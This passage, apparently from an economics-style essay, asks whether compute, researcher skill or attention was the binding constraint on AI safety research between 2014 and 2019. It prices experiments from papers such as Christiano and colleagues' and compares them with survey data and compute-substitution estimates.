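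Costs clearly rose within this group of papers. The 2014 and 2017 papers all cost less than $5,000, and the 2018 and 2019 papers all cost at least $35,000. The error ranges for Christiano and colleagues' paper and the cheapest later papers overlap slightly, but the difference would disappear only if several estimates were wrong in ways that exaggerated it. It is harder to say whether the typical safety paper became more expensive, because the table includes none of the small studies from 2018 or 2019. For example, the 14 CIFAR models that Shafahi and colleagues list with training times took about 356 GPU-hours in total, not much more than the experiments by Mądry and colleagues two years earlier.

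The published total also doesn't always show how much a group would need to get started, because it can be high due to one large run or hundreds of small ones.

| Paper | One full run | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|
| Leike and colleagues | 1 core-hour | $0.06 |
| Goodfellow and colleagues | 3 GPU-hours | $2 |
| Saunders and colleagues | 18 machine-hours | $17 |
| Christiano and colleagues | 24 K80-hours | $25 |
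| Ibarz and colleagues | 120 P100-hours | $175 |
| Mądry and colleagues, wide CIFAR-10 network | 90 Titan X-hours | $260 |
| Ziegler and colleagues, summaries | 1,700 V100-hours | $4,200 |
| Kannan and colleagues | 7,600 P100-hours | $11,000 |
| Xie and colleagues | 6,700 V100-hours | $17,000 |

By this measure, the paper by Ibarz and colleagues moves from second most expensive to the middle of the list. A group with $2,000 for computing could have trained about 11 of its agents, enough to test the idea on a few games, but not one of the ImageNet models. Gridworlds, small image classifiers and single Atari games were cheap to try. The experiments a small group could not afford to start were those that needed large images with many attack steps, or reinforcement learning on a large language model.

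## Was compute, talent or attention the binding constraint?

Of the nine papers priced so far, five needed less than $5,000 of rented computing and four needed at least $35,000. This difference doesn't establish that compute held back the more expensive research and not the cheaper kind, because the figures cover only what researchers paid for the compute they used. Whether compute was a constraint depends on what they would have done with more.

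### When an input is binding

An input is the binding constraint if a little more of it would have raised research output the most. GPU-hours and engineer-months have no common unit, so the easiest comparison is between a dollar's worth of each.

Compute can be the binding constraint even when it is a small share of the cost. Suppose every study by a university group takes 5 engineer-months, costing $50,000, and 2,000 GPU-hours, worth $2,000, so compute is about 4% of the cost. The group has enough people for ten studies a year, but its share of the university cluster is 8,000 GPU-hours a year and its grant doesn't allow cloud rental, so it finishes only four. Another $2,000 worth of GPU-hours would allow a fifth study, while another $50,000 worth of labor wouldn't add any.

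If the group could rent GPUs at a dollar an hour, it would spend another $12,000 and finish all ten. A small cost share is therefore evidence that an input was plentiful only if the group could buy more at the same price. A group that can do so, and that divides its budget well, moves money between inputs until an extra dollar adds the same output whichever input it buys. If doubling every input would double output, 10% more of one input then raises output by about 10% times that input's share of the cost. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses similar weights to measure research effort at AI companies, multiplying the growth of each input by its share of spending.

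For the running example, the central estimates were $15,000 for computing and at least $200,000 for labor at industry pay. Computing was at most 7% of the total, so 10% more computing would have added about 0.7% to output, while 10% more labor would have added about 9%. This applies to OpenAI and DeepMind, which could buy what they wanted, but not to the group with the cluster quota.

Economists have a similar problem when they ask why a country stays poor. Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco (2005), in *Growth Diagnostics*, argue that a government should start with the obstacle whose removal would help growth the most, which may not be the largest one. They show how to find it by comparing Brazil and El Salvador, which both had low savings and little schooling. Savings fell short of demand only in Brazil, where the central overnight interest rate had exceeded 30% after inflation. El Salvador's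 lending rates were among the lowest in the region, and when Salvadorans abroad sent more money home, domestic saving fell by almost the same amount and investment hardly changed. The wage gain from schooling was among the highest in Latin America for Brazil, but below average for El Salvador.

Santos and Hani (2021), in *Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth*, describe four tests, which they adapt from Hausmann, Klinger and Wagner (2008), in *Doing Growth Diagnostics in Practice*. If an input is binding:

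- its price is high, or buyers would pay a high price if they could;
- output moves when the supply of the input changes;
- people go to some trouble to get around the shortage;
- activities that need little of the input do better than those that need a lot.

The last test is hard to use here. Safety research from this period includes a lot of work without experiments, but a shortage of either compute or engineers would produce that, because experiments need both.

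### The affordability argument

The low costs suggest an argument that compute did not hold the field back:

1. The published experiments cost little.
2. Small groups could have paid for them.
3. A group that can pay for its experiments would not produce much more if it had more compute.

The first premise is true of the 2014 and 2017 papers in the table but not of the later ones. Even the early papers are a biased sample, because only experiments that somebody could afford became papers. Suppose researchers had 100 ideas, of which 60 cost $1,000 each and 40 cost $100,000 each, and nobody could pay for the expensive ones. Only the 60 cheap ideas would become papers. Someone could estimate the cost of every paper correctly and still not see that compute had blocked 40% of the ideas.

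Researchers choose projects to fit the compute they have. *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) surveyed AI researchers in the United States in 2022. Over the previous two years, 43% had never rejected a project for lack of compute, so more than half had done so at least occasionally. One respondent wanted more compute but deliberately picked projects that didn't depend on it, and added that "there are several lifetimes worth of projects in these areas". This answer confirms that compute influences which projects researchers choose, but it also suggests that this may do little harm if the projects that need less compute are just as good.

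If a shortage of compute had been the main reason for small safety experiments, researchers at companies with plenty of compute should have run much larger ones. In 2017, two safety teams at such companies didn't. Leike and colleagues at DeepMind published gridworld runs that cost about $25, while another DeepMind team used roughly $50,000 worth of compute on Rainbow that year. The running example, from OpenAI and DeepMind, cost about $4,900. By 2018, some researchers at these companies did run much larger experiments, and Kannan and colleagues used all the compute they had.

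The problem with the second premise is access to hardware. A researcher may have money for salaries but none for cloud machines. Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *$100K or 100 Days*, asked 50 academics about their hardware, and 85% had no cloud budget at all. The typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time, and some waited two or three days for a GPU to become free. On four K80s, the running example's published Atari runs would have taken 49 days, and the whole project about 146. The survey recruited through word of mouth, Twitter and Slack, which may have attracted people with complaints, and models in 2024 were much larger than in 2017. It is still a useful reminder that knowing the rental price of GPUs doesn't tell us whether researchers had the budget to pay it.

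Free hardware can let researchers use more compute than their spending suggests. In a survey by CSET, a Georgetown University research center, Gelles and colleagues found that academics spent significantly less money than industry researchers on their most compute-intensive project but reported similar GPU-hours. The survey didn't account for differences between GPUs, so the academics' hours may have been on slower cards. Academics were also more likely to report that their compute needs had grown faster than their access, but most didn't consider compute a major reason to leave for industry.

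The free credit for a new Google Cloud account more than covered a single Atari run, so access to compute was hardly an issue at that scale. Running the full set of published experiments required a university group to have either a few thousand dollars it could spend on rental or a generous share of a cluster.

The third premise leaves out speed. Testing one idea on one Atari game with three seeds takes 72 K80-hours, so a group waits three days for each answer with one machine and one day with three. Renting three machines for one day costs the same, at hourly prices, as renting one for three days. A group that rents can therefore get answers faster at no extra cost, which isn't possible for a group with only its own machine.

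One such test could cost about $15, which is what Rahtz paid in *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper* to run three seeds of Pong for 10 hours each on an 8-core machine. His runs used 16 workers, so giving each worker a full core would raise the price to $30. Sixty tests would cost $900 to $1,800. More machines don't always mean faster progress, though, since Rahtz got more done once he ran fewer experiments.

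Renting does much less to relieve a compute shortage when a single run is large. A group with eight V100s could have trained the larger ImageNet network from Xie and colleagues only about ten times a year, and a bug that ruined one attempt would have wasted a month. Renting 128 GPUs would have been much faster, but each attempt would have cost almost $17,000.

Some experiments also had to wait for a pretrained model. Until OpenAI released the model in August 2019, outsiders who wanted to repeat the GPT-2 experiments by Ziegler and colleagues had to pretrain their own. The release made compute much less of a constraint for them. More compute alone would not have made these experiments possible in 2015, because somebody still had to work out how to build such a model.

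### Where compute was binding

The evidence that compute was the binding constraint is strongest for adversarial training on ImageNet. Training a single model cost $11,000 to $17,000 at a time when many groups had no cloud budget. In 2019, Shafahi et al. and others developed training methods that needed less compute, which they would have had less reason to do if compute had been plentiful.

The supply test supports the same conclusion, though less clearly. To show that compute had been the binding constraint, an estimator would have to find that small groups published more such papers after methods that needed less compute appeared, and rule out that the increase came from the topic becoming more popular.

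Fine-tuning large language models from human preferences fits the same description, except that a small group with free GPUs would still have needed tens of thousands of dollars for labels.

The binding constraint can also change over time. In the Dominican Republic, according to Hausmann and colleagues, modest reforms led to more than a decade of fast growth, until a banking crisis exposed the country's weak institutions. The institutions had been weak all along, but this mattered more as the economy grew. Similarly, compute could have mattered little in safety research while the field consisted mostly of small experiments, then mattered a great deal once researchers wanted to test their methods on realistic images and text.

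### How early the running example could have run

The timing of a paper provides a separate test. If compute was the binding constraint, the paper should have appeared soon after its experiments became affordable. A long delay must have another cause.

For 2014 and 2015, the best available price is the $0.65 an hour that Amazon probably charged for a machine with a K520 GPU. An Atari run spent most of its time waiting for CPUs, and the older machine may well have had fewer of them, so suppose that each run took two to three times as long as on the 2017 machine. One run would then have cost

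$$48 \text{ to } 72 \text{ hours} \times \$0.65 \approx \$31 \text{ to } \$47$$

The 195 full-length runs would have cost about $6,100 to $9,100. The whole project, assuming it cost three times as much, would have come to about $18,000 to $27,000. These figures depend on a price from an anonymous comment and a guess about speed. Even if they are too low by a factor of three, a group could have tested the idea on one game with three seeds for less than $450. The robotics experiments were cheaper because they needed only CPUs and probably took about an hour per run.

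The computing for a basic version was affordable by 2014 or earlier. The algorithms and tools came later. The table uses the years of the works cited in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, which may differ slightly from when the software became available.

| Ingredient | Use in the experiments | Year |
|---|---|---|
| Reward learning from comparisons | The basic method | 2012 |
| MuJoCo | Simulated robots | 2012 |
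| Arcade Learning Environment | Atari games | 2013 |
| Atari network | The agent's network | 2015 |
| Trust region policy optimization (TRPO) | Training the robots | 2015 |
| The algorithm behind A2C | Training the Atari agents | 2016 |
| TensorFlow and OpenAI Gym | Software for all experiments | 2016 |

The robotics part could have started in 2015 if a group had been willing to write more of its own code. That was 18 to 30 months before June 2017. The project itself probably took 6 to 12 of those months, which leaves a delay of 6 to 24 months. The last ingredients for the Atari part date from 2016, so its remaining delay is between zero and a year.

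An Atari version might have been possible slightly earlier with a different algorithm. Christiano and colleagues preferred methods like A2C because the predicted reward keeps changing while the agent learns. Ibarz and colleagues later got good results with an agent that reuses stored experience, which makes it closer than A2C to the well-known Atari agent of 2015. But their agent included later improvements, so its success doesn't prove that the 2015 agent would have worked.

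Compute doesn't seem to explain any of the remaining delay, because both parts were already affordable when the algorithms appeared. Complete neglect of the idea doesn't explain it either, since *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* cites a dozen papers from 2011 to 2016 on reinforcement learning from ratings, rankings or preferences. But the closest of these used small tasks, such as a system with four degrees of freedom (independent ways to move), and assumed the reward was a weighted sum of hand-coded features.

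The missing step was to combine this idea with deep reinforcement learning, which took people who could get the new algorithms to work and also cared about learning from human judgments. A lack of talent and a lack of attention are both plausible explanations for a delay of a year or so. Few people had experience with TRPO in 2015. Interest in safety was also recent, since the works on misaligned AI that the paper cites date from 2014 and 2016. The first author of one of the 2016 works is Dario Amodei, who also co-wrote the running example. We can't tell from the timing whether talent or attention mattered more.

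### Skilled people or interested people

Santos and Hani make a distinction that helps with this question. A country's firms may lack skilled workers because too few people have the skills, or because skilled people go elsewhere, as when talented graduates wait for government jobs. More training helps in the first case, but in the second the newly trained people may also end up elsewhere.

In AI safety, the first case is a shortage of talent and the second is mostly a shortage of attention. They should look different to an observer:

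| Observation | If skilled people were scarce | If interest was scarce |
|---|---|---|
| Job openings in safety | Many applicants, but few with the right skills | Few skilled people apply |
| New training programs in AI | More safety papers a few years later | Most graduates choose other topics |
| A prominent researcher takes up a safety question | Little change at first | More papers within months |
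| Skilled people who hear the arguments | Already working on safety | Many are unconvinced or prefer other work |

High pay alone doesn't distinguish the two. Deep learning researchers earned high salaries because companies across the technology industry wanted them, and safety groups had to compete with those salaries. A university that paid $50,000 a year, including overhead, could lose a skilled and interested person to a company that paid three times as much. More money would have helped in that case, even though the person had both the skill and the interest.

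The number of people is more informative. Riedel and Deibel list 92 formal technical safety papers for 2019. If each took 15 engineer-months, as in the running example, the total was 1,380 engineer-months, or about 115 people working full-time for a year. This is probably too high for the papers they list, because theory papers often have one or two authors, but their search also missed some papers.

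Gelles and colleagues found email addresses for 27,172 authors at US institutions who had published in 20 leading AI journals and conferences between 2016 and 2021. Even if only a third of them were active in 2019, that would be roughly 80 times the estimate for technical safety research, without counting anyone outside the United States. Between 15% and 20% of the survey's respondents worked on reinforcement learning. The same share of the active authors would be more than a thousand people, so it is hard to believe there was a general shortage of people who could run an Atari experiment.

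Work on adversarial examples is further evidence that attention was the binding constraint. Many machine learning researchers studied them, probably without transformative AI in mind, using the same skills and often the same small image datasets that a safety researcher would use. This suggests that enough people were available to work on a question when mainstream researchers found it interesting.

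The gridworlds are the best evidence that attention was the binding constraint. They needed very little compute, and most didn't require deep learning, because textbook methods that store a value for each situation in a table can handle such small grids. Such work could have appeared years earlier if somebody able to design good test problems had thought that side effects or a hidden score deserved them.

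Design ability makes the distinction less clear. Rahtz found coming up with good ideas harder than implementing them. Turning a vague worry about future AI into a concrete experiment is also a skill, and a person can publish regularly at top conferences without having it. If this was the scarce skill, the 27,172 authors are the wrong group to count. More interest would still have helped, but probably after a delay while people learned which questions were worth asking.

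There is also direct evidence that practical skill in deep reinforcement learning was scarce, such as the months Rahtz lost to a single mistake. Companies set up training programs, such as Google's residency and OpenAI's Scholars program, which they have less reason to do when they can easily hire people who already have the skills. But OpenAI hired Daniel Ziegler after six weeks of full-time study. Someone with a suitable background could evidently learn the missing skills in weeks, so a shortage of this kind should not have lasted long if many such people were interested.

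Tech Brew's *AI Hiring Is Hard, but That Doesn’t Mean There’s a Skills Gap* (2021) reports that CSET found little evidence of a massive AI skills gap and thought any shortage was probably limited to a small set of specialized roles. Talent could still have been the binding constraint in safety, because a new research field depends on such roles.

Funding gives a rough check on whether a lack of money limited this research. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, awarded about $7 million to 37 projects, mostly from a donation by Elon Musk. The average grant, about $190,000, was slightly less than the running example's combined cost of labor and computing at the lower industry rate, and several times its computing cost. A typical grant could therefore have paid for a small experimental project, especially at a university. Some of the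 money went to economics, law and theory, so the total overstates what was available for experiments. The cluster of experimental papers in 2017 would fit a delay of about two years between funding and publication, but a handful of papers can't show that the grants caused it.

### Later surveys of researchers

The CSET survey included a question close to the definition of a binding constraint: if the budget for their current or most recent project doubled, what would respondents spend the extra money on first? According to Gelles and colleagues, 52% would hire researchers, programmers or engineers, about a fifth would buy compute, and a similar share would collect or clean data. Respondents had also rejected and abandoned projects more often for lack of data or available researchers than for lack of compute.

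Of all respondents, 90% rated specialized knowledge, talent or skills as very or extremely important to their most significant project, compared with 52% for large amounts of compute. This is weaker evidence than the previous result, because people who are asked why their own best work succeeded have an obvious reason to mention skill.

Averages also hide the fact that researchers who used more GPU-hours worried more about compute and changed their plans more often because of it. This fits the safety papers, where compute was a minor issue for gridworld experiments and a major one for ImageNet experiments. Researchers' preferences may partly explain the link, as Gelles and colleagues point out, because people who like large experiments will both use more compute and want more of it.

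The survey has clear limits as evidence about safety research from 2014 to 2019. According to CSET's *Compute Survey 2022*, the main survey ran in June and July 2022, when models were much larger. Respondents were AI researchers in the United States, with no special focus on safety. Of about 31,000 people on the list, 533 responded, including 123 who didn't finish. Their answers also can't separate talent from attention. "Researcher availability" might be low because nobody had the skills, or because the people who had them were busy with something else.

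### Can more researchers replace more compute?

How much a shortage of compute matters depends on whether people can make up for it by designing better experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They assume that compute $K$ and labor $L$ combine into research effort $F$ as

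$$F = \left(\gamma K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-\gamma) L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

where $\gamma$ is the weight on compute. The elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, describes how easily one input can replace the other. At $\sigma = 0$, each experiment needs a fixed amount of both, as in the example of the university group. Above 1, the two are fairly good substitutes.

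Whitfill and Wu estimate $\sigma$ from how companies responded to prices. If wages rise relative to the price of compute and a company then uses much more compute per employee, compute must be easy to substitute for labor. Their basic model gives $\sigma = 2.58$. The estimate is $-0.10$ in a second model, where the relevant input is the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

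Suppose compute and researchers have equal weight, and a laboratory gets ten times as many researchers with the same compute. Its research effort rises by a factor of 4.6 if $\sigma = 2.58$, but doesn't rise at all if $\sigma = 0$.

The data can't settle which model is right, with only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always one third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for OpenAI that year, in which experiments took 90% of research and development compute and final training runs 10%. The two figures may define training differently. Assuming the wrong ratio would do no harm if the true ratio was constant, but could distort both results if it changed over the years.

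The second model is particularly fragile. Because research compute is calculated from training compute, the same variable appears on both sides of the regression, and the estimate depends only on how headcount moved with relative wages. The first model is also somewhat unstable. Its estimate falls from 2.58 to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculate compute prices differently, and the lower figure no longer clearly indicates easy substitution. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, describe the findings as inconclusive.

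The two models correspond to different kinds of safety paper. The size of a gridworld or Atari experiment stays fixed, and researchers can often learn the same thing from fewer runs or an easier task. But a smaller experiment, however well designed, may not show whether a method still works on the largest current models. In Whitfill and Wu's data, compute became much cheaper relative to wages between 2014 and 2024, but the price of one experiment at the size of the largest models rose faster than wages. Compute would therefore have become less of a problem each year for a researcher who kept working on Atari, but more of one for a researcher trying to keep up with the largest models.
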